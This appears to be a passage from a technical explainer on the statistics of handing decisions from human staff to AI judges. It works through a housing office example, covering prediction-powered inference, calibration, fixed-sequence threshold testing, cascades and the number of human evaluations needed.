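*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how much the corrected figure varies in large samples. For the housing office, its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. The office could instead ignore the predictor and use the 360 agreements in 400 directly, with a standard error of 1.5 points. So when the human decisions come from a random sample of the same backlog, the correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the human decisions alone.

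The correction is more useful when an organisation can measure the error rates once and apply them to cases with a different agreement rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs of comments with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its counts across 65,704 pairs, with intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the rates. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates across the whole set. The housing office would have to make the same assumption if it reused last spring's t and f, which would be risky if the AI had since changed, because the new version might make mistakes that the predictor had never encountered.

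### Adding up probabilities

The predictor could instead give each report a probability of agreement, and the office could average the probabilities. Suppose 80% of reports are simple, with a 95% chance of agreement, and 20% are complicated, with a 70% chance. A predictor that knew these chances exactly would still call every report "agreed", because agreement is always more likely than disagreement, and the count would be 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives

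0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%,

which is correct.

This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the AI and staff agree on 70% of the reports that the predictor gives a 70% chance of agreement. The share of trees in a random forest that vote "agreed" is not automatically calibrated, so the office would have to check it against human decisions. Unell and colleagues' model would probably fail this check, because they gave acceptances and rejections equal total weight in training even though acceptances were more common.

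Calibrated probabilities can also become wrong over time. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) notes that both counting and averaging are biased towards the rates in the training data. For example, suppose the predictor that recognises 99% of agreements and half of disagreements was calibrated when overall agreement was 95%. At that time, 97.4% of the reports it called "agreed" were real agreements, as were 27.5% of those it called "not agreed". If true agreement falls to 80% while t and f stay the same, averaging these old probabilities gives 89.9%, while the correction formula gives 80%.

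The reverse can happen when the mix of reports changes. If complicated reports rise from 20% to 50% of the total, but the chance of agreement on each kind stays the same, averaging gives the correct new rate of 82.5%. The correction formula fails here because a predictor that calls everything "agreed" has t equal to f, so the formula divides by zero. The office can't tell from the predictions alone which kind of change has occurred. Estimating accuracy without new human decisions always requires an assumption about what has changed, as a later section explains.

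### Prediction-powered inference

A better use of the predictor is to measure its average error on a random sample of the cases being forecast and subtract that error from the forecast. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method based on this idea for combining a small set of human or laboratory measurements with many predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the prediction model.

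In the housing office's backlog, the predictor calls 94.1% of all reports "agreed". In the random sample of 400, it calls 376, or 94%, "agreed", but staff actually agreed with the AI on 90%. The forecast was therefore four points too high in the sample, and the estimate for the backlog is

94.1% + (90% − 94%) = 90.1%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version. Let gⱼ be the prediction for case j, either a probability or simply 1 for "agreed" and 0 for "not agreed", and let aᵢ again be 1 for a real agreement and 0 for a disagreement. With N cases that only the predictor has assessed and n that people have also decided,

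Â = (λ/N) × Σ gⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − λgᵢ).

The first sum runs over the N cases and the second over the n. λ sets how much weight the predictions get. With λ = 1 the estimate is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it is the agreement rate in the human sample. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased.

With λ = 1, the estimate equals 90% + (94.1% − 94%), which is the human figure plus a small adjustment. The adjustment is needed because, by chance, the random sample contained a slightly larger share of reports that looked difficult than the whole backlog did. The predictor makes the estimate more precise by removing some of this chance variation.

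The squared standard error for λ = 1 is approximately

Var(a − g)/n + Var(g)/N.

In the sample, a − g is 1 for the four agreements the predictor missed, −1 for the 20 disagreements it missed, and 0 for the other 376 reports. Its variance is 0.058, compared with 0.09 for a. N is so large that the second term adds almost nothing. The standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.2, and the 95% interval narrows from 87.1%–92.9% to 87.7%–92.5%. Without the predictor, the office would need about 600 human decisions to get an interval this narrow.

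The gain is smaller when the predictor is weaker. If it predicted "agreed" for every report, a − g would vary as much as a, and the interval would not narrow. A poor predictor can make the interval wider. With λ = 1, one that correctly predicted only 80% of agreements and half of disagreements would raise the standard error to 2.3 points. A suitable λ, about 0.15 here, prevents this by giving the predictions little weight, but the interval is then only about 2% narrower than with the human decisions alone.

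If N is much larger than n and the office chooses the best λ, the width of the interval is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual agreement. The housing office's predictor has a correlation of 0.62, which makes the interval about a fifth narrower. For the hospital model, the highest correlation at any of the five cut-offs is 0.34. That would narrow the interval by 6%, about as much as adding 50 human decisions to the original 400. An office would have to decide whether this justified building and maintaining a second model. The gain also shrinks when few cases remain, because chance variation in the predictions then matters more.

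These intervals are approximate, so when the sample contains few or no disagreements, the exact limit from the previous section is safer.

The sample must also be random and kept out of the predictor's training data. The records in IBM's design meet neither condition, because the assistant usually picks the items that are hardest for it and the assessor trains the predictor on the results. The 2022 labelling tool by Desmond and colleagues combined this kind of selection with representative sampling, but used the items from both to train the assistant. An organisation could adapt the design by having the person also label a random batch at each checkpoint, without seeing the predictions. The assessor would use this batch only to measure the predictor's error, and would have to correct for repeated testing if it could approve a handover at any checkpoint.

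## Automating only the cases where agreement is likely

With 380 agreements in 400 reports, the housing office can't show that the AI meets a 5% tolerance across all reports. The office may still be able to show this for some reports by setting a confidence threshold and measuring disagreement only among those that score at or above it.

### What a higher threshold gains and costs

Suppose the scores of the 400 reports in the comparison sample look like this:

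| Confidence threshold | Reports at or above it | Disagreements | Disagreement rate | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.995 | 180 | 2 | 1.1% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| 0.98 | 310 | 7 | 2.3% | 77.5% |
| 0.95 | 350 | 12 | 3.4% | 87.5% |
| None | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 100% |

Raising the threshold can only take reports away from the AI, so the automation rate falls or stays the same. The disagreement rate usually falls too, but it can rise. If the AI misread a common phrase and gave reports containing it the highest scores, a higher threshold would keep those mistakes and remove reports the AI had marked correctly.

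Partial automation can save more than full automation. At the costs used earlier ($4 for a review and $60 for a disagreement), automating every report saves about $20,000 a month. Using a threshold of 0.98 saves about $41,000 a month, because staff still review most of the reports that would have led to disagreements.

Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 reduces the saving to $34,000. The 40 extra reports include five disagreements, so on average each costs $7.50 to automate and only $4 to review. The disagreement rate for all reports above 0.95 is still only 3.4%, because the easy reports bring down the average. An office that automates as many reports as its tolerance for disagreement allows may therefore automate some that staff could mark more cheaply.

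### Why a score of 0.95 need not mean 95% agreement

Confidence scores, like an agreement predictor's probabilities, are calibrated if they match the actual agreement rates. The scores in the table are not calibrated, because staff agreed with the AI on only 35 (87.5%) of the 40 reports that scored between 0.95 and 0.98.

The usual measure of this gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the cases into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with its agreement rate, and averages the differences:

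ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |agreement rate in b − average score in b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in group b.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and actual agreement, for AI judges, which are models that choose the better of two texts. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, a collection of paired chatbot answers. Its ECE was 0.217 when the researchers used the probability it gave to its own choice as its confidence score. These scores were consistently too high, so they must have averaged about 94%. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers gave nearly the same ECE, 0.215. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, agreed with people on 61.8% of comparisons and had an ECE of 0.374.

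An office can use scores that are too high if it measures the agreement above each threshold instead of treating the score as the agreement rate. The scores do need to rank reports well, with more agreement among high-scoring reports than among low-scoring ones. Calibration doesn't ensure this. An AI that agreed with staff on 95% of reports and gave every report a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the reports on which it agreed with staff from the rest.

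*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of chatbot answers. The model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.146 against 0.239. But the stated confidence ranked cases no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.497, compared with 0.658 for the probabilities.

Some false confidence comes from the order in which the answers are listed. Many AI judges favour whichever answer comes first. Badshah and colleagues therefore ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the two probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a 95% chance to whichever answer comes first. Answer A then gets 95% in one order and 5% in the other, which averages 50%, so the method favours neither answer. In most of the paper's tests, this produced a lower ECE than asking once. The housing office could do the same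 by listing "urgent" first in one request and "routine" first in the other, then averaging the results.

### Choosing the threshold

Choosing the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement rate is within the tolerance is the obvious method, but the true rate may still exceed the tolerance. In the table, this method would hand over every report, because 20 disagreements in 400 is exactly 5%, even though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.2%.

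Jung and colleagues use a stricter procedure. Its aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(AI's decision = human's decision | score ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where λ is the chosen threshold, α the tolerance and δ the failure probability. For the housing office, it works like this:

1. Before comparing any answers, choose α and δ and list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the n reports that score at or above it, and the d reports among them on which the AI and staff disagree.
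3. Calculate the upper limit on the disagreement rate from d and n, using the exact binomial method from earlier.
4. If the limit is no higher than α, move to the next threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If the strictest one failed, automate nothing.

With α and δ both at 5%, the office gets these results:

| Confidence threshold | Disagreements | Upper limit | Result |
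|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | Pass |
| 0.995 | 2 of 180 | 3.5% | Pass |
| 0.99 | 4 of 250 | 3.6% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 7 of 310 | 4.2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 12 of 350 | 5.5% | Fail, so stop |

The AI can therefore decide reports that score at least 0.98, which is about 15,500 a month.

The first threshold must be low enough that at least 59 reports score above it, or it has no chance of passing. If only 20 did, the upper limit would be 13.9% even with no disagreements, and the procedure would stop at once. The office may choose the threshold by counting scores, as long as it hasn't yet looked at the agreements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, dropped thresholds with fewer than 25 cases when they used this kind of test on an image classifier, with a tolerance of 15%.

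### Why trying many thresholds is safe

Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a threshold that is barely too loose, so testing many thresholds raises the chance that at least one wrongly passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this chance as 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ for m independent tests, where δ is the chance of a false pass in each test. With 20 tests at 5%, that is 64%. Tests of nearby thresholds share most of their cases, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

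One remedy is to divide the failure probability among the thresholds, as with planned looks at the data. With 20 thresholds, each would get 0.25%, and the office would need 117 reports without a disagreement to pass the first threshold, instead of 59.

The procedure of Jung and colleagues avoids this drawback by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, a method called fixed-sequence testing. Suppose the true disagreement rate, which the office doesn't know, is within 5% at every threshold down to 0.98 and above 5% at 0.95. Passing any of the first four thresholds is not a mistake, so the office can go wrong only by passing 0.95, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If 0.95 fails, the office tests nothing lower. The chance of a mistake therefore depends only on the test at the first threshold that is too loose, however long the list is.

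Researchers differ on whether fixed-sequence testing requires disagreement between the AI and humans to fall steadily as scores rise. Jung and colleagues say the method works because disagreement nearly always rises as the threshold falls, and two of the 2026 papers described below treat this as an assumption the guarantee depends on. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that any testing order is valid if it is chosen without looking at the comparison data, and that a good order only raises the chance that more thresholds pass.

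Angelopoulos and colleagues are right, because the argument above uses only the fixed order and the stopping rule. Badly ordered scores reduce how much the office can automate, but they don't make the automated decisions less safe. Suppose the AI disagreed with humans most often where it was most confident, with eight disagreements among the 100 top-scoring reports. The upper limit would be about 14%, so the procedure would stop immediately and automate nothing, even if a lower threshold would have met the tolerance.

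The stopping rule is essential, though, because an office that continued after a failure and used the lowest threshold that passed would have many chances of a false pass. The proof in *Trust or Escalate* also takes a limit that holds for one threshold fixed in advance and applies it to the threshold chosen from the data, a step that is valid only with the stopping argument.

### The 2024 experiment

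Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts for which people had chosen the better of two summaries. They set a target of 90% agreement with the human majority and allowed a 10% chance of missing it. They used 500 randomly drawn cases to set the thresholds, measured agreement on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Automation rate | Runs that met the 90% target |
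|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set at a score of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen by observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full procedure, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing the threshold by the observed rate failed about half the time, as expected. This method picks the loosest threshold at which the observed rate meets the target, so the true rate is about as likely to miss the target as to meet it. The full procedure met the target almost twice as often and automated only two percentage points less. The testing method doesn't account for all of this difference, because the full procedure also used different models and a better confidence score.

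The results were similar for chatbot answers with a target of 85%. The full procedure met the target in 91.0% of runs and automated 63.2% of cases. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed agreement rate met the target in 54.4% of runs. These models are now obsolete, and a current one would probably allow more automation, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the model.

The researchers also asked three to five people to judge each of 600 chatbot comparisons. An average of 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on the cases the procedure automated, compared with 81.5% on the cases it left to humans. Staff in a partly automated office should therefore expect harder reports and more disagreement among themselves.

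### Simulated annotators and escalation

The better confidence score came from a method that Jung and colleagues call Simulated Annotators. They give the model a few examples of one person's past choices and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new case. They repeat this with examples from other people, typically five examples from each of five people, and average the probabilities the model gives each answer. The answer with the highest average becomes the decision, and that average is the confidence score, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

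On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. The housing office could do the same with reports that five of its officers had marked.

Imitating particular people may not account for much of the gain. When the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with coin flips, the ECE was still only 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705. Most of the improvement on this dataset seems to come from asking the model several times with varied examples. Real choices helped more on the summaries, where the ECE was 0.039 with real choices and 0.079 with coin flips.

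In the chatbot test, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the automation rate from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the fees for OpenAI's models. The extra fees might still be worthwhile for the housing office, which saves a $4 review for each report the AI takes over.

The three models form a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, evaluates each case first. If its score is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, then by the same rule to GPT-4-turbo, and finally to a person. The researchers set each model's threshold using only the cases that the earlier models had left undecided, and allotted each threshold a third of the failure probability.

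The guarantee also holds for the whole cascade. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so it can exceed the tolerance only if at least one model's rate does, and the three models' chances of exceeding it add up to at most δ. But splitting δ three ways means that each model needs 80 reports without a disagreement instead of 59, and the later models have fewer cases to test on.

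With a target of 80% agreement with people on the chatbot comparisons, the cascade automated 77.6% of cases for about a fifth of the cost of asking GPT-4 about every case. A cascade without GPT-4 automated 68.3% for about an eighth of that cost. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of cases, which is below the target.

### A looser guarantee

The method in *SCOPE* automates more because its guarantee is weaker. It accepts the loosest threshold at which

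d ≤ α × n − 1.

For the housing office, a threshold of 0.95 now passes, because 12 is less than 0.05 × 350 − 1 = 16.5. A full handover fails, because 20 is more than 19. The automation rate is therefore 87.5%, up from 77.5% under Jung and colleagues' procedure.

This rule limits the error rate averaged over all the comparison samples the office might have drawn. It doesn't ensure that the threshold from any one sample will probably keep the error rate within the limit. In the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9% with a limit of 10%, which suggests that many of the individual samples led to rates above the limit.

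The looser rule might suit an organisation that sets new thresholds every week and cares about its average over the year. The housing office will draw one sample and use the result for months, so it needs the stricter guarantee.

### Three extensions from 2026

#### Learning to rank cases

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network is a kind of agreement predictor, but they use it to rank cases rather than count agreements. The bias that makes a count inaccurate does no harm here, because the office still measures the disagreement rate above each threshold.

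The network takes as input the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. It trains on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and learns to score the first higher than the second by a margin. A larger margin separates the two kinds of case more clearly but is harder to achieve, so the method adjusts the margin during training.

For Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, the method put 28% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% for Simulated Annotators. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. It also sends many more requests to the judge, because for every case it uses all 155 different sets that can be formed from five examples from each of five people.

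With a target of 85% and a failure probability of 10%, at least about 90% of runs should have met the target. The results for one cascade of three models were:

| Dataset | Runs that met the target, Simulated Annotators | Runs that met the target, learned score | Automation rate, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
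| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The learned score did better on every dataset, but on two of them its success rate was still far from 90%. Jin and colleagues blame such failures on scores that don't rise with agreement. That explanation doesn't work, because badly ordered scores should reduce automation without changing the success rate. Random splits also make the cases used to set the thresholds similar to the test cases.

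Chance variation in the test cases could explain some of the failures, but not the worst result. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, the cascade that used the judges' raw probabilities automated 58.6% of cases and never met the target in 1,000 runs. The experiment probably departed from the procedure, perhaps by continuing to search for a threshold after one had failed. The figures are therefore weak evidence against fixed-sequence testing, but a good reason for an organisation to check its chosen threshold on fresh cases.

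#### Looking for evidence before asking a person

A low score sometimes means only that the AI lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had AI judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge's uncertainty was too high, the system searched the web and asked the judge again with the top three results. If the uncertainty was then above a second threshold, the system sent the case to a person.

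At an error limit of 20%, this raised the automation rate for one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on the NQ-Open question set. The housing office could similarly look up an address's repair history when the AI is unsure about a report, though staff in the comparison would need to see the same history.

There are three reasons for caution about the 82%. First, the researchers searched all pairs of thresholds and took the pair that automated the most, without fixing an order or correcting for the search. When they divided the failure probability among all the pairs, the 82% fell to 5%. That correction is much too severe, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. The researchers expect a properly corrected figure to be much closer to 82%, and the average error rate stayed within the limit in all their tests. But the guarantee does not apply to the 82%. Testing the pairs in an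 order set beforehand would be a better solution.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of harder questions, the automation rate rose from 5% to 74%. The paper credits the search results, but its comparison table shows a rate of 57% with the second set of instructions and no search results, so much of the improvement may come from the new wording.

In these tests, another AI model determined the correct verdict on each answer by comparing it with reference answers. The experiment therefore measured accuracy against those references, not agreement with human decisions.

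#### Choosing among more than two options

Many organisations have to choose among several options. The housing office might have to send each report to one of ten trades, such as plumbing, electrical work or roofing. The AI then divides its probability among ten options, and the highest probability predicts agreement less accurately.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a higher threshold came with lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on the summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. A random order would give about 50%.

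The method splits the decision into two stages. The first produces a shortlist that should contain the human's choice at least 90% of the time. To set the shortlist's length, the office would check where the AI ranked the human's choice in each past case. With 999 past cases, it would sort these ranks from best to worst and take the 900th. If that rank is 3, the shortlist is always the AI's top three options.

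In the second stage, the AI picks the top option on the shortlist if that option leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise leaves the case to a person. Fixed-sequence testing sets the margin so that, when the human's choice is on the shortlist, the AI picks it at least 90% of the time. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the best version met this target in 95% to 97% of runs, depending on the dataset, and automated 64% to 72% of cases. The one-stage version with the same kind of score met it in 71.7% to 79.3% of runs and automated 50% to 58%. Without any threshold, the judge agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of cases. (The one-stage failures raise the same puzzle as those of Jin and colleagues, since fixed-sequence testing should have kept them to about 10%.)

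Multiplying the two rates requires an extra assumption. The shortlist contains the human's choice in 90% of all cases, but the office needs to know how often this happens among the cases it automates. Li and colleagues assume that requiring a larger margin never makes the shortlist more likely to miss the human's choice. Their data support this assumption, but it could fail for an AI that is most decisive when it has misunderstood the question. The office can avoid the assumption by measuring how often the AI's final pick matches the human's.

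### Averages, single cases and small groups

All these methods limit the average disagreement rate across the automated cases, but the chance of disagreement on a particular case can be much higher. In the housing office's sample, the AI disagreed with staff on 2.3% of all reports that scored at least 0.98, the threshold for automation, but on 5% of those that scored between 0.98 and 0.99.

Groups of tenants can fare worse still. Suppose the AI decides 15,000 reports a month, and 5% of them come from tenants who write through a translation app:

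| Reports | Number a month | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 750 | 150 | 80% |
| Other | 14,250 | 450 | 96.8% |
| All automated reports | 15,000 | 600 | 96% |

The overall agreement rate is 96%, which is within the 5% tolerance for disagreement, and the guarantee holds. But the AI disagrees with staff on one translated report in five, and these reports account for a quarter of all disagreements. Automating them also loses money, because the disagreements cost an average of $12 per report, while a review costs $4.

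The office could easily miss this in its comparison sample, because only about 16 of the 310 reports that scored at least 0.98 would be translated. If the true agreement rate on these were 80%, there would still be at most one disagreement among the 16 about 14% of the time. Raising the threshold may not help, since the AI may be just as confident about a bad translation as about a clear message.

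Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to apply several limits at once. They used the method for different kinds of error, such as missing an object in a photograph and mislabelling it, but it also works for groups. The office would set one limit for all automated reports and another for translated ones, and accept a threshold only if it passed the tests for both. The office doesn't have to divide the failure probability δ between the two limits, because a threshold that breaks either one would be accepted only if it wrongly passed the test for that limit, and the chance of this is at most δ.

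Finding enough cases can be difficult. To show 95% agreement on translated reports, the office needs at least 59 of them above the threshold, with no disagreements. A random sample would need about 1,200 automated reports to include that many. The office can check far fewer by sampling translated reports more heavily and weighting the overall agreement rate to correct for the oversampling. If translated reports still fail the test, the office can leave them all to staff and automate the rest. The same approach works for urgent reports, which are also about 5% of the total and where mistakes are much more serious.

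The office can only set limits for groups it has thought of and can identify in its records. If it doesn't record which tenants use a translation app, it can't test them separately. Also, with enough categories, every tenant belongs to some group too small to test.

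## How many human evaluations a safe handover needs

The housing office could show with 59 comparisons that disagreement is below 5%, but only if the AI agreed with staff on all of them, and few AI systems are that good. The number of comparisons to plan for depends mainly on the margin, which is the gap between the tolerance and the AI's true disagreement rate. With a 5% tolerance, an AI that disagrees on 1% of reports has a margin of four percentage points, and one that disagrees on 4% has a margin of one point.

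### The margin and the inverse-square law

Let p be the true disagreement rate and α the tolerance. The office wants an AI that exceeds the tolerance to pass with a probability of at most δ. It also wants a good AI to pass most of the time, so let η be the chance that it turns down an AI whose true rate is p. The number of evaluations it needs is roughly

n ≈ [z_δ √(α(1 − α)) + z_η √(p(1 − p))]² / (α − p)²,

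where z_δ is 1.64 for δ = 5% and z_η is 1.28 for η = 10%. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin takes about four times as many evaluations:

| True disagreement rate | Margin | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 150 |
| 2% | 3 points | 320 |
| 3% | 2 points | 830 |
| 4% | 1 point | 3,700 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | 15,600 |

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the test approves the AI at most 5% of the time, no matter how many evaluations it uses.

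A confidence threshold can widen the margin. At a threshold of 0.95, the office observed a disagreement rate of 3.4%. If that were the true rate, staff would have to mark about 1,600 reports to get enough above the threshold. At 0.98, the observed rate was 2.3%, and on the same assumption they would have to mark about 520. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 would therefore cut the marking by about two thirds, but would also reduce the share of reports automated from 87.5% to 77.5%. Because the observed rates are only estimates, the office should plan for a smaller margin than those rates imply.

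### Threshold-based auto-labelling

Services like Amazon's Ground Truth label large datasets with a method called threshold-based auto-labelling. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, worked out how many human labels it needs. The method runs in rounds:

1. People label a random validation set and a small batch of training examples.
2. The system trains a model on the training examples and runs it on the validation set.
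3. It finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate on the validation set is within the target. It may first add a safety allowance to the error rate, to cover chance.
4. It labels every remaining item that scores at or above the threshold, then removes those items from the pool. It also removes the validation items that score as high, so that the validation set still resembles what is left.
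5. People label some of the items that the model finds most uncertain, and the system retrains the model and repeats the process.

A weak model can label a lot of data accurately this way. In one test, the data formed two concentric circles, one for each label, and the model could only separate labels with a straight line. No line does better than guessing on the whole set, but a line can cut off a piece of the outer circle so that every point well beyond the line has the same label. The system labels that piece, removes it and draws another line. With a target of 1% error, it labelled nearly all the points and stayed within the target. Training a single model and then applying a threshold labelled only about 25%.

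But the target is only reliable if the validation set is large enough. In a test on artificial data, again with a 1% target, the average results were:

| Validation cases | Error, no allowance | Error, with allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.10% | 3.10% |
| 400 | 1.97% | 1.65% |
| 800 | 1.64% | 1.08% |
| 1,200 | 1.39% | 0.78% |
| 2,000 | 1.28% | 0.54% |

With 100 cases, the allowance made no difference. A threshold can hardly meet a 1% target on 100 cases unless it produces no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero, and so is the allowance, which is a quarter of it. An exact test would have approved nothing, because showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error.

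More validation data didn't solve the problem on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 pictures in 200 categories. With a 10% target and no allowance, the error rate stayed near 14% as the validation set grew from 4,000 to 10,000 pictures. One likely reason is that the system set a separate threshold for each category, so even 10,000 pictures left only about 50 per category. It also picked the loosest threshold that seemed good enough, which favours thresholds that looked accurate by chance. With the allowance, the error rate was between 9.0% and 10.6%, but the allowance reduced the share labelled automatically from 44% to 32% at 10,000 validation pictures.

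On film reviews with two possible labels, however, the average error with 200 validation cases was 4.77%, which met the 5% target without any allowance.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that, for this method, keeping the true error within ε of the validation error requires a number of validation cases proportional to 1/ε² in each round. With too few cases, there is at least a one in four chance that the true error exceeds the validation error by more than ε.

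AWS accepts datasets of as few as 1,250 items for automatic labelling, but strongly advises at least 5,000. With 1,250 items, the validation set would have 250. Even if all 250 scored above the threshold, showing 95% agreement at the usual 5% failure probability would require six or fewer disagreements (at most 2.4%).

### Testing many rules with one set of verdicts

Cho and Sun use human verdicts to test rules for releasing answers that one AI component writes and another scores. For example, a rule might release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 and give the task to a person after four failed attempts. Combining three score thresholds with limits of one to ten attempts gives 30 candidate rules.

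Fixed-sequence testing works best when the safest rules come first, but here it is hard to tell which are safest. On difficult financial questions with a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second attempt raised the error rate among released answers from 13.46% to 14.44%. With a threshold of 1.00, allowing ten attempts instead of one lowered the error rate from 6.25% to 1.48%.

The procedure is:

1. Fix the tolerance α, the failure probability δ, the candidate rules and the number of expert evaluations.
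2. For each pilot task, pick one of the thresholds at random. Run the AI until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out.
3. If an answer reaches the threshold, have an expert judge it. Otherwise, just record that none did. Stop once the experts have made the planned number of judgements.
4. For each rule, count the judged answers that it would have released (R) and the errors among them (B). Then calculate the chance of B or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α, which is the rule's p-value.
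5. Decide which rules pass, using a method called weighted Holm.
6. Of the rules that pass, choose the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If none passes, send every task to a person.

The experts judge the exact answers that the AI would have released. A stricter threshold makes the AI keep revising, so it may release different answers to the same task under two thresholds, and a verdict on one answer is weak evidence about the other. But if an answer passes on the third attempt, the verdict applies to every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more attempts.

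Weighted Holm divides δ among the rules before the pilot. Testing starts with the rule whose p-value is smallest relative to its share. If the p-value is no larger than the share, the rule passes, and the method redistributes its share among the remaining rules. At the first failure, that rule and all the remaining ones fail. Several rules can be tested on the same verdicts, because the method doesn't require independent tests.

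Cho and Sun give larger shares of δ to the rules that allow all ten attempts, since these automate the most at each threshold. With 30 rules and δ = 10%, each ten-attempt rule starts with 1.1% and each of the others with 0.25%. For a ten-attempt rule to be the first to pass at a 5% tolerance, it therefore needs 88 judged answers without an error. If the organisation had chosen that rule in advance and tested no others, 45 would have been enough.

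### The financial questions

Cho and Sun took their 8,495 financial questions from the MultiHiertt benchmark. They set 1,000 aside for a final check and used the rest to simulate 30 pilots for each number of evaluations. The tolerance was 5%.

| Expert evaluations | Average automation rate | Error among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
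| 4,000 | 21.67% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

Progress was less gradual than these averages suggest. With 1,000 evaluations, 27 of the 30 pilots approved nothing, and three approved a rule that required a perfect score within ten attempts. With 5,000 evaluations, 29 pilots approved that same rule. It released answers to 250 of the 1,000 final questions, and three were wrong. So the extra evaluations mostly raised the chance of approving one good rule. The error rate hardly moved because the pilots that approved a rule kept arriving at the same one, and the researchers checked it on the same questions each time.

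A rule with 1.2% errors needed more than a few hundred evaluations, despite its margin of nearly four points, because most of the evaluations went to answers released at the other thresholds. The AI reached a score of 1.00 on 25% of the final questions and the lower thresholds on more than 80%. At most about 13% of the evaluations, or roughly 130 out of 1,000, could therefore concern the rule that eventually passed. To first pass with 130 judged answers, a rule can have no more than one error.

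Relying on the AI's scores without any human evaluation worked badly. The researchers tested six versions of a rule that released an answer after three or five high scores in a row. Four had error rates between 5.72% and 8.17%, and the other two automated 1.3% of tasks or less.

The method worked less well on a subset of 1,676 difficult questions. At a 5% tolerance with 800 evaluations, no rule passed in any of the 30 pilots, although the strictest ten-attempt rule had an error rate of 1.48% on the questions used for the pilots. At a 10% tolerance, that rule passed in 22 of the 30 pilots, and the average automation rate was 10.63%. The looser tolerance widened the gap between the rule's error rate and the tolerance from 3.5 points to 8.5. It also cut the number of error-free answers a rule needed to be the first to pass from 88 to 43.

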